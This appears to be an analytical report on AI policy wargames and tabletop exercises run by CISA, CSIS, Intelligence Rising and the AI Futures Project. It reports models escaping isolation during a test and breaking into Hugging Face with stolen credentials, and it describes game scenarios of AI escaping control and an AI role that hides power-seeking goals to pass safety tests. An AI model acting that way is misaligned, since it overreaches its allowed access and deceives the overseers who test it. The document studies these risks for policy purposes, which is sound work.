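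The choice of exercise method could matter most for policy on open-weight models. In the FlowGPT sessions, the trouble in turn 2 came from a capability that anyone could obtain. In Ottawa, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, and the discussion summary emphasises distributed control. A cabinet that had attended only the FlowGPT sessions would want to restrict powerful models, while one that had attended only the Ottawa event might want to spread them. Both can be right about different levels of capability. Wide access to an excellent hacking tool helps criminals immediately, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence could permanently threaten everyone's freedom. The difficult decisions concern models between these levels, and participants were not asked at either event what level of capability should trigger restrictions.

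Participants at both events wanted agreed triggers for government action. The Europeans needed a trigger based on harm, so that a cabinet would know when a wave of attacks had become a national emergency. Participants in Ottawa asked for objective measures of AI progress, with specific responses once a system crossed a given level. Triggers based on AI progress could give governments more time, but they require reliable tests, and governments would have to answer the objection that nothing bad has happened yet.

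A broad workshop can help officials choose which crisis to play next. Several of the Canadian proposals would benefit from a dedicated exercise, especially one scenario's emergency plan to shut down the internet and large amounts of computing infrastructure if a rogue AI escaped. A cabinet that had to give the order would quickly want to know who could carry it out, how hospitals would keep working, and how anyone would tell the public that the emergency was over.

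## Exercises with US agencies and members of Congress

Most of the AI in the US exercises already existed or seemed likely within a year or so, whereas the officials in Ottawa discussed AI that might exist in 2030. The US government's own AI exercises began with the question of who should call whom after somebody attacks a system that uses AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, ran two exercises of this kind in 2024 and wrote a playbook based on them. In a 2026 exercise, members of Congress defended US transport networks against an AI agent that played China.

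### Rehearsing with the companies

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to work through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Defense and Justice took part, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and at least nine other companies.

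Participants in the Reston exercise worked through their own organisations' procedures, so someone from a cloud company could describe what that company would do after a break-in. This makes their answers more reliable than those in RAND's exercises, where many players play officials whose jobs they have never held. However, a company has reasons to make its procedures sound better than they are when the FBI and several competitors are listening.

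CISA published the scenario document so that other organisations could reuse it. According to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a bulletin from WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities, the document has three modules, each with new information for the players, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes". The organisers had therefore decided beforehand what outcomes each discussion should reach. That is sensible for practising a procedure, but it makes the players' agreement weak evidence that the procedure is good.

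The exercise mainly concerned present-day threats. Clayton Romans, who helped lead CISA's joint work with companies, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that it explored "threats we are seeing now". Another participant, Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the group also speculated about future methods of attack. The most practical gain Romans described was that government and companies learned whom to contact on the other side.

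Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco later that year. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and infrastructure operators used the exercise to test a draft of the playbook. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two events, so the second probably drew around 100. Running one exercise to find problems and another to test a draft is better than running either alone. RAND says it plans to have players critique a finished playbook, while CISA had players test a draft within months of its first exercise.

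### A playbook for sharing information

CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, about seven months after the first exercise. It explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and, according to CISA, what the agency may do with those reports. It is much narrower than the playbooks RAND's players asked for, because it covers reporting problems such as a compromised model but not switching off dangerous robots or rebuilding a water system.

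In *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas, who works on AI security and took part in the June exercise, praised it and wanted CISA to run more. But Lucas argued that even this narrower problem, "information sharing", covers too many situations to count as one problem. A single group may contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different powers and aims, so a company might gladly tell one something it would hesitate to tell the other. Lucas suspected that channels for sharing already existed, and that companies didn't use them because the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits.

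If he is right, a document that explains how to share information will be of limited help. For example, if a cloud company finds a serious flaw in a customer's AI system, a prompt warning might protect a hundred other businesses, but some of them compete with the customer, who may take its business elsewhere. The playbook addresses one of the company's worries by explaining what CISA may do next, but it can't do much to keep the customer from leaving. Companies also rely on legal protection from a 2015 information-sharing law, which will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

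Lucas also questioned whether an AI security incident differs much from an ordinary one. He saw AI as a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams would fit into their existing procedures, with some adjustment for speed. Participants who spoke to Axios thought an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook.

An incident in July 2026 gives each side some support. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, which any competent security team already looks for. But the best records of the intrusion were held by staff at OpenAI, which had not meant to attack anyone. A procedure for reporting a hostile outsider would not necessarily lead the victim to call them.

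### What became of the playbook

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the CISA unit that had run the exercises, was responsible for the updates. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors for much of its daily work. In July 2025 a large contract with one firm expired, and a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of that firm's contractors in the unit had fallen from more than 100 to ten.

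The agency also lost people who knew the subject. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported that Lisa Einstein, who had facilitated the June exercise, had become CISA's first chief AI officer. She left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026. By then the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with, a problem Romans said the first exercise had helped to sort out. Many of the working relationships probably ended when staff left, even though the document remained, so such exercises are worth repeating whenever the staff changes.

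The White House also ordered a centre for sharing information about AI security in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official could not say when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the administration launched a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services could share vulnerabilities that AI had found. President Trump had told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Cyber Director to set it up, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

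CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted in June that the agency was ready to play a leading role, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But by November the White House had a new AI task force, and CISA was missing from public discussion of it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A company that followed the playbook today would therefore report to an agency with a marginal role in the government's response.

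The exercises were not a failure, because they quickly led to a finished document and no four-hour discussion could have protected CISA from budget cuts. Some experts doubted how well the agency protected infrastructure even before the cuts, and in 2026 it was planning to hire more than 300 people. But the players assumed that CISA would be available to coordinate, and removing it halfway through an exercise would have been a useful test of that assumption.

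### Congress plays against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026, the think tank CSIS ran a game for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. The players included Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest, Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, and committee staff, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

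The scenario begins in summer 2027, when China holds a huge military exercise that cuts Taiwan off. American officials can't tell whether China is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. US intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The members, acting as US officials and advisers, had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make matters worse.

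An AI agent called Red Kraken played the role of Beijing. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding write that CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent also drew on studies of cyber strategy, including some by CSIS, and on a second agent that predicted American moves.

The game was partly about AI progress, but only a small amount of it. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), its purpose was to examine what would follow if China obtained AI at the level of Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that is very good at finding flaws in software. McCaul put China three to five months behind the United States, which would give Beijing a comparable system well before summer 2027. The scenario is therefore about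 a rival catching up with an existing capability, unlike the leap to AGI in RAND's Two Moonshots.

### How the token rule works

Each side had a limited supply of tokens to divide among ten attack surfaces, the parts of the transport system that an attacker could target. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness (keeping track of ships), freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned what CSIS calls the AI layer: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics optimisation and prompt injection, in which attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

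Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has ten tokens and the American team puts one on every surface.

| Attack surface | American tokens | Attacker's tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | 1 | 4 | Attacker wins |
| Logistics optimisation | 1 | 4 | Attacker wins |
| Freight rail | 1 | 2 | Nobody wins |
| Each of the other seven | 1 | 0 | Nobody wins |

The attacker wins two surfaces and the Americans win none, although both sides used the same number of tokens. If the Americans had put two tokens on each traditional target and none on the AI layer, the attacker could have ignored the traditional targets and won three AI surfaces by putting three tokens on each. To protect every surface from an attacker who might put all ten tokens on one target, the Americans would need eight tokens on each surface, or 80 in total.

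Game theorists call this general type of contest a Colonel Blotto game. In the standard version, both sides commit their forces at the same time. CSIS describes Red Kraken as responding to the American team's defences, which would give the attacker a large additional advantage.

### The three moves

The American team first split its tokens between traditional infrastructure and the AI layer. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. Even a delay that short could hold up troops and munitions, and congestion at a few terminals can disrupt trucks, trains and warehouses far inland.

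In the second move, the members protected the major transport nodes but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also attacked logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals. The US military hires private companies for much of its transport, so an attacker can slow the military down without attacking a military network.

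The Americans again defended a broad range of targets in the third move. This time Red Kraken attacked undefended AI-enabled software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and assigns scarce transport capacity. It could corrupt the data and permissions behind these systems, leading American planners to send supplies to the wrong place while everything appeared to be working.

### What came from the rules and what came from the members

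The rules can explain much of Red Kraken's behaviour. Any attacker that wins by concentrating its tokens will put them on weak points if it knows something about the defences. A very short computer program with no information about China could do this. The agent's training may matter more in explaining which weak points it chose, such as the ports it focused on early.

CSIS's choices also influenced which targets were attacked. It put five AI targets on the board because it thought they would tempt an attacker, and a team with too few tokens to cover ten surfaces was likely to leave gaps. The third move shows how an attacker could exploit such a gap, but it isn't evidence that Chinese planners would rather corrupt scheduling software than block a railway.

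The same goes for buying time, which Jensen and Harding call Red Kraken's "theory of victory". The scenario had already given Beijing the aim of delaying American deployment. A lead of three tokens doesn't correspond to any set number of days, so the three to five days of port disruption must have been a judgment by the designers or the agent.

The members chose how to distribute the tokens. Their broad defence may have been reasonable under this rule, although it looks naive in CSIS's account. In the invented example, the even spread loses two surfaces and the defence focused on traditional targets loses three. Their neglect of logistics software is harder to explain. Red Kraken attacked it in the second move, and the agent still found AI-enabled logistics software undefended in the third. The members may think of infrastructure mainly as physical places, or they may have judged that the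 ports mattered more, but one group playing for one afternoon is too little evidence to tell which.

The discussion was probably more informative than the tokens, especially on whether to move American forces. But reporters left after the opening remarks so that members could speak candidly, and neither CSIS nor the committee describes what the members concluded on that question.

McCaul's public comments are a poor substitute. He said Taiwan was badly prepared, suggested adding cyber weapons to American arms sales, and called for a decisive American lead in AI, but the game's three moves tested none of these ideas. He also gave inconsistent estimates of the Chinese threat. The committee's press release quotes him as saying both that China is "three to five months behind us" and that it is "no longer months behind us". The game couldn't settle which was right, because it assumed from the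 start that China had a capable system.

In an earlier game in 2023, members of the same China committee advised a fictional president during a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said beforehand that he hoped they would leave with "a sense of urgency", according to DT Next's *Lawmakers war-game conflict with China, hoping to deter one*. Because creating urgency was an aim of the game, any alarm the members felt afterwards would be weak evidence about the danger itself.

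### What an AI opponent adds

In the 2023 game, two specialists from the think tank CNAS played China. Human experts can explain their moves and improvise, but they are expensive, and few legislatures can get them for dozens of afternoons. An AI agent can play the same scenario a hundred times, so organisers could give the defenders an extra week of warning, or more help from private companies, and see whether the outcome changed. The best argument for using agents is that exercises with busy officials almost never allow such comparisons.

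CSIS claims more for Red Kraken. Jensen and Harding write that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Their evidence is that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese operations, such as those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure. But CSIS trained the agent on Chinese operations, so some resemblance was to be expected. The claim would be more convincing if specialists on the Chinese military couldn't tell the agent's moves from those of an experienced human player, or if the agent predicted an operation that was missing from its training data. Researchers have compared AI and human players in other wargames, and CSIS could do the same with Red Kraken.

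An agent that learns from past operations may also be least reliable when AI is advancing quickly. It has no record of what Beijing would do with a hacking system far better than any China has had before, which is the situation in RAND's Cyber Surprise. The agent also draws on CSIS's own studies, so some of its output about Chinese strategy may repeat what CSIS already believed.

CSIS recommends that Congress fund agent-driven games, the kind CSIS runs, across several agencies, and work with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS" to test bills against an AI opponent while drafting them. CSIS has an obvious interest in this, but the idea deserves a trial. Legislators could play a scenario many times with and without a proposed law and compare the results. However, deciding what the law does inside the game is difficult. If the designers assume that a grant programme gives each port two extra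 tokens, the ports will do better because of that assumption.

Some of the other recommendations are only loosely connected to the game. CSIS calls for a lasting renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law and longer-running cybersecurity grants to states and local governments, but no move compared a country with these measures to one without them. Its proposal to map the commercial software and AI systems that military mobilisation depends on fits the second and third moves much better. That mapping would be worth doing even if Red Kraken proved a poor imitation of Beijing, because other attackers could exploit the same dependencies.

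### Emergency services and a possible Chinese AGI

Two smaller exercises in early 2025 looked at very different levels of AI capability. On 30 January, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, brought local public safety agencies, federal agencies and national public safety associations to an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia. They discussed how AI could delay responses, shut down emergency systems for long periods or make people stop trusting first responders. The center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes scenarios that used AI tools already available at the time and focused on threats expected over the next six to 12 months.

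This suited the players, because a manager of emergency call centres can say much more about a flood of fake calls in cloned voices than about superintelligence. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the discussions a "wake-up call" and said the threat was outpacing preparedness. He may be right, but his organisation exists to campaign for stronger AI safety policy, and its public account doesn't list the specific gaps that the players found, which a county would need to know to improve its emergency service.

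On 8 April, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The players were symposium attendees, who came from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They represented bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign powers, including China. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and later the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

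This is the only exercise in the group that deals directly with AGI, and it combines problems that RAND keeps in separate scenarios. The combination is realistic in one important way, because if a laboratory reported that it might have lost control of a model just as a rival seemed to reach AGI, officials would have to choose between slowing the laboratory down and letting it continue, with good reasons to fear both.

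The public record contains more about how hard the players found this than about what they chose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one player, Peter Huang, as saying, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that would cover every such threat. His remark is weak evidence about the US government, because symposium guests playing roles other than their own might not know what plans the CIA has. Serving officials from the relevant agencies could check it fairly easily by playing the same scenario with whatever plans they have.

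## Games in which players race to build advanced AI

In a race game, teams play states and AI companies over several simulated years. Their choices determine how fast AI advances, who leads and how much anyone spends on safety, and AGI arrives only if a player pays for the research. The symposium guests in Washington, by contrast, learned from a briefing that China might have discovered AGI, which their own decisions had not brought about. Similarly, RAND's Two Moonshots scenario opens with a Chinese crash programme, which the people playing China in a race game would have to decide to start.

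Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these games, grew out of the role-play session of July 2017. Its designers wanted to explore plausible AI futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They classify it as a tabletop exercise because one facilitator can run it in an afternoon, but it works more like a small wargame.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. By 2025 the organisers also offered OpenAI and DeepSeek as teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Eight to 12 people usually play, with two or three on each team. A full game takes four to five hours, and the short version takes about three.

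In each turn, which covers two simulated years, a team can take up to two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to a naval blockade, but a government that uses both on an election has none left for AI. The team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which others.

Most of the documented games used a version in which the tree has two lanes. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research advances through four levels. At level 4, a team can build either an AI agent that pursues goals of its own or a broad collection of AI services that together can do much the same work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much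 as farming or the steam engine did.

Teams commit to decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep any decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the decisions at once, using dice and four numbers that each team accumulates: soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and a budget. New AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, which reduce a global stability score unless someone addresses them. The score starts at 7 out of 10.

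The rules let players propose almost anything, so the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether a proposal is feasible and what effect it has. The three senior facilitators handled some important matters slightly differently, including the nationalisation of companies and the safety of an advanced AI system.

The designers made AI advance faster than their median forecasts. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, and a short timeline also kept the politics familiar. To the designers' chagrin, the accelerated timeline proved more accurate than they had intended. This supports the technology tree, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the political rules.

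### One turn, step by step

Suppose the simulated year is 2026. The American ban on chip exports below comes from a game in Paris that TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes. The other policy actions are typical of earlier games, but their combination, the research choices and the numbers are invented.

| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Blocks all chip exports to China; gives more visas to AI researchers | Automated search for software flaws |
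| China | Secretly hacks Alphabet to copy its research; invests in chip factories | AI safety |
| Alphabet | Opens research centres in Europe and Africa; hires away rivals' staff | Secretly, the next level of the tree |
| Tencent | Funds university scholarships; recruits through its video games | The next level of the tree |

The facilitator starts with the public actions. The export ban reduces the research capacity of both Chinese teams. It also makes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. The moderator in Paris announced the same consequence. Global stability falls from 7 to 6.

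China then tries to hack Alphabet. Its cyber power is 5 and Alphabet's is 3, so the facilitator decides that the attempt succeeds on a roll of three or more, a two-in-three chance. The die shows four, so the facilitator privately gives China the results of Alphabet's secret research and tells Alphabet nothing.

In the following turn, Tencent, with China's help, reaches the next level at about the same time as Alphabet, despite having fewer chips. The American team may conclude that its export ban is leaking and tighten it, although the cause was theft. Alphabet sees no reason to spend more on security. China now has better technology, a shortage of chips and a stronger motive to seize the factories in Taiwan. If the Americans later discover the hack, they may mistake it for retaliation, even though both teams chose their moves at the same time.

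The teams in the game contribute to a crisis that none of them wanted, and each has a different and partly mistaken idea of how it came about. A tabletop exercise could begin with the same crisis, but its players would have had no part in causing it and would all start from the same briefing.

### What three facilitators remembered

The published findings cover nearly 200 hours of play across 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. They come from the recollections of the three senior facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and write the study.

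After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form listing the main events and ranking how prominent 11 themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. Facilitators filled in the form for only 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also produced a report for the client. The study's fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a refresher document based on their own forms. The three facilitators then answered the study's questions separately, and in a joint session they grouped the answers into themes and discussed them.

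The three facilitators sensibly wrote separately at first, since the most confident of them could otherwise have set the list. But they had compared notes for years and had run some of the games together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. People also remember dramatic endings better than dull ones. The study often reports that something happened in "most" or "a few" games, but these are rough estimates because the records are incomplete.

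The groups that played were not the people whose behaviour the game simulates.

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

No government department appears on the list, although an official could have attended as part of another group. All five conferences were effective altruism events, and members of that movement often worry about catastrophic AI risks. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

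These players probably knew far more about AI than an average cabinet does and much less about running a ministry, so the findings about bureaucracy are rather weak. But their background makes the findings about recklessness more interesting, because players who were already concerned about AI safety still raced once they had a company to run.

### Governments that react too late

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. Government players dealt with problems that the latest products had already caused and seldom prepared for the next ones. Some were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large numbers of jobs or reach level 4. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen to 2 or 3.

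This comes partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. Each government gets two policy actions every two years, which is too few to keep up with a long list of concerns one at a time. A real government has thousands of staff and can work on many problems at once, though its leaders' attention is also limited.

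The designers let government teams act early by spending an action on licensing or on a forecasting office, but teams seldom did, and the rules do not explain why. The facilitators thought that players struggled to invent effective regulations under time pressure, and concluded that governments should bring in outside experts early. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on research into possible rules for advanced AI, but they left games that used it out of the study. Comparing games with and without it would show whether governments react late because they lack ideas or because they prefer to spend their actions on something else.

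Acting early was not always enough. Sometimes a government took strong measures on AI safety and then switched to other goals in later turns, as if it had solved the problem. A two-hour crisis exercise can't reveal this kind of neglect, because officials already know from the briefing what to worry about.

American elections, which take place every second turn, were another distraction. Government players often used their actions to improve their party's chances. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new team usually broke with earlier agreements, and games tended to go worse afterwards. The facilitator decides the election by rolling a die and assessing conditions in the country, but the players decide what the new president does. They varied widely in how they played Republican presidents, and even Americans found it hard to switch parties mid-game. This makes the finding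 poor evidence of what a particular party would do, though it is a useful warning that a long-term agreement has to survive a change of government.

### National blocs and stolen research

The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team, though nobody told them to. Their players often spent most of the game at the same table, planning moves together. American companies also tended to side with the US government, but they wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were more likely than the Chinese company to act without their government's knowledge.

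Full nationalisation was rarer on the American side. The facilitators treated it as acceptable in China but made it harder in the US by requiring extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Late in the game, the US government more often formed a partnership with a company, and the company frequently kept the final say over whether to release its most advanced AI.

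The players who portrayed Beijing also seemed at least as careful about AI safety as those who portrayed Washington. This impressed the facilitators, who over the years became more accepting of China winning the race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. But the players were mostly American and European, and many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. Only one of the 43 games took place in Asia, in Singapore. The games are therefore better evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese officials than of how those officials would behave.

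Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in the series. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft an obvious move for the second bloc. A successful theft could erase years of advantage in a single roll, and teams that had neglected security often found out only at the end. Pooling defences helped but did not reliably prevent theft.

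The rules encourage some of this, since cyber power is one way to win and teams can use it in secret. But the incentive to steal doesn't depend on the game's mechanics. If a model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, every dollar the leader spends on research makes theft more attractive, unless the leader also spends more on security. Spending more on security leaves less for speed, and a company that thinks it is in a close race will be reluctant to slow down.

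Chips were the other contested resource. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its leading chip factories because it needed computing power. This set Western companies back but did not stop AI progress, and it made everything else more dangerous. Facilitators also noticed that a military build-up was sometimes less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, perhaps because everybody could see the military build-up and respond to it.

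### How the race ends

More than one team often reached level 4 on the final turn. Each of them then rolled separately to find out whether its AI was safe, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. With one system, the world's chance is 80 percent. With two it is 64 percent, with three 51 percent and with four 41 percent. A race that produces several winners is therefore much more dangerous than any one company's estimate of its own risk would suggest. (The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all the companies use the same safety methods, they may succeed or fail together.)

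Agreements have a similar weakness. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build level-4 AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. If four parties each independently have an 80 percent chance of complying, all four comply only 41 percent of the time.

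The players also knew that the game was about to end. Game theorists have long recognised that cooperation is fragile in the last round of a repeated game, because nobody can punish a cheat afterwards, and that players who expect this may start cheating sooner. Real governments have to live with their reputations. But if leaders believe that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others, they would face something like a last round and might behave as the players did.

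In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from building AGI. Most of these were cyberattacks, but some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Facilitators came to think that a good outcome would often require a treaty guaranteeing the losers' autonomy, because a government that expects to survive its rival's victory has less reason to start a war over it. This seems right, but the treaty would also need some technical means of enforcement, since a leader with AGI might be able to break it without consequences. Nobody in the games had a convincing way to enforce it.

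The result that should worry a company's board most is that no team ever took the option to delay releasing level-4 AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered it in almost every game. Teams did sometimes agree to pause development before anyone had reached that level, when stopping was easier because no team was one move from winning, and those games frequently went better.

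Players risked nothing real when they refused to wait, and they may have liked the idea of a memorable, disastrous ending. A real executive, whose family would live with the result, might hesitate, but would also have investors, a much larger possible reward and perhaps a sincere belief that the rival was less careful. The games don't show which pressures would be stronger, but they do give a government reason not to rely on a voluntary delay at the last moment.

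### The Paris game and the White House sessions

Twelve people played the Paris game, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers, with Gruetzemacher as moderator. An hour in, the American team had banned chip exports to China, and war over Taiwan looked more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team put any resources into safety that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe if this continued.

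The teams kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, found software flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with nanotechnology.

The officials' presence seems to have made little difference to the pattern, though this was only one game, and TIME did not report which players argued for what. The ending also depended heavily on the rules. The nonprofit behind the game expects very powerful AI within a few years and considers it highly likely to be dangerous, and the rules include both assumptions. A player who rejects them can reasonably reject the extinction ending. The players' choice to keep putting more powerful AI ahead of safety research after Gruetzemacher's warning is harder to dismiss.

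Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a "more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong. Facilitators have the impression that players' beliefs change considerably during a game, and they planned a separate evaluation using surveys and interviews. Such an evaluation would be useful to a government only if the evaluators checked on players again some months later and asked whether they had done anything differently at work.

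Serving American officials have also privately gamed an AI race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 for the possible arrival of AGI. The meetings took place in the White House Situation Room, with officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the science policy office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, "playing them against each other" under different conditions.

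These sessions had the right participants, and they predate most of the exercises that think tanks have run for officials. Their details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how they ended. He has said that officials should take the possibility of a dramatic loss of control seriously and that safety is part of winning the race, but he may well have thought so without the sessions. His successors in the Trump administration were more sceptical of such risks. The White House may also have lost whatever the officials learned in 2022 when those officials left.

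### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, runs a race game that covers a shorter period with faster AI progress. In one exercise, the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. Players acted as governments, leading AI companies and the AI safety community, and one person played the AI systems.

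The main difference from Intelligence Rising is that a person plays the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising a die decides whether an advanced AI is safe. The AI player draws goals that may be harmless, harmful or a mixture, and pursues them for the rest of the exercise. The player can therefore conceal the AI's aims, bargain and exploit quarrels between people. The disadvantage is that the AI's plans depend on that player's skill and reflect how a human thinks.

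One player described very different results from two of these exercises. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the more worried and competent one, the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily.

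The player's explanation was bargaining power. The United States had more computing power, so China would probably lose the race without an American deal and would accept almost any offer that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the deal, the Americans could refuse and probably still win. China could not persuade even Brazil to back its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington.

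Whether American leaders would accept a deal to share the future with China depends mainly on how likely they think the AI is to escape control. Suppose, for illustration, that they value victory at 100, a shared future at 50 and a catastrophe at 0, and expect to win the race unless the AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe. If they put the risk of escape at 20 percent, racing is worth 80, so they refuse the deal. If they put it above 50 percent, racing is worth less than 50, so they accept. China's negotiating skill matters much less than their estimate of the risk, which the organisers of these exercises set when they described the roles.

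The two games suggest that a Chinese government that wanted a pause would struggle to get one from a more powerful rival that was not worried. They don't show that American leadership would succeed. One game of each kind is also very little evidence. Another participant thought that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and a different person playing China might have done so.

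"Optimal China" also produced some problems that a list of policy options would probably miss:

- The companies' safety tests looked for blatant misbehaviour. The AI sought power but had ethical limits, so it passed tests for things it would never have done.
- Leaders needed AI advisers to keep up, which gave the AI a way to influence all of them. The player doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as the one in the game.
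- During a struggle inside one company, a great deal depended on who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's standing instructions.
- Missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable.

If Taiwan's factories add 3 percent to the world's AI computing power each month and strikes destroy 70 percent of the existing stock, the same monthly output then adds 10 percent to what remains. Bombing data centres to slow AI down would therefore raise the stakes of a conflict over Taiwan, possibly within days.

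The project uses its exercises to write scenarios. Wargames contributed to AI 2027, in which a race to superintelligence leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, also drew on tabletop exercises and discussions with policymakers and staff at leading AI companies. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

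Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues present the deal as a recommendation and only its later effects as predictions. They argue that a policy's supporters should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it works, because the attempt exposes steps that don't make sense. They call this scenario scrutiny. It is good advice, but a writer controls every character in the story, whereas in an exercise the person playing Brazil can refuse to cooperate. Games are most useful to a scenario writer when they produce such a refusal. AI 2040 would be easier to evaluate if it showed which parts of the plan had failed in play and what the writers changed as a result.

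### What several turns reveal about policy

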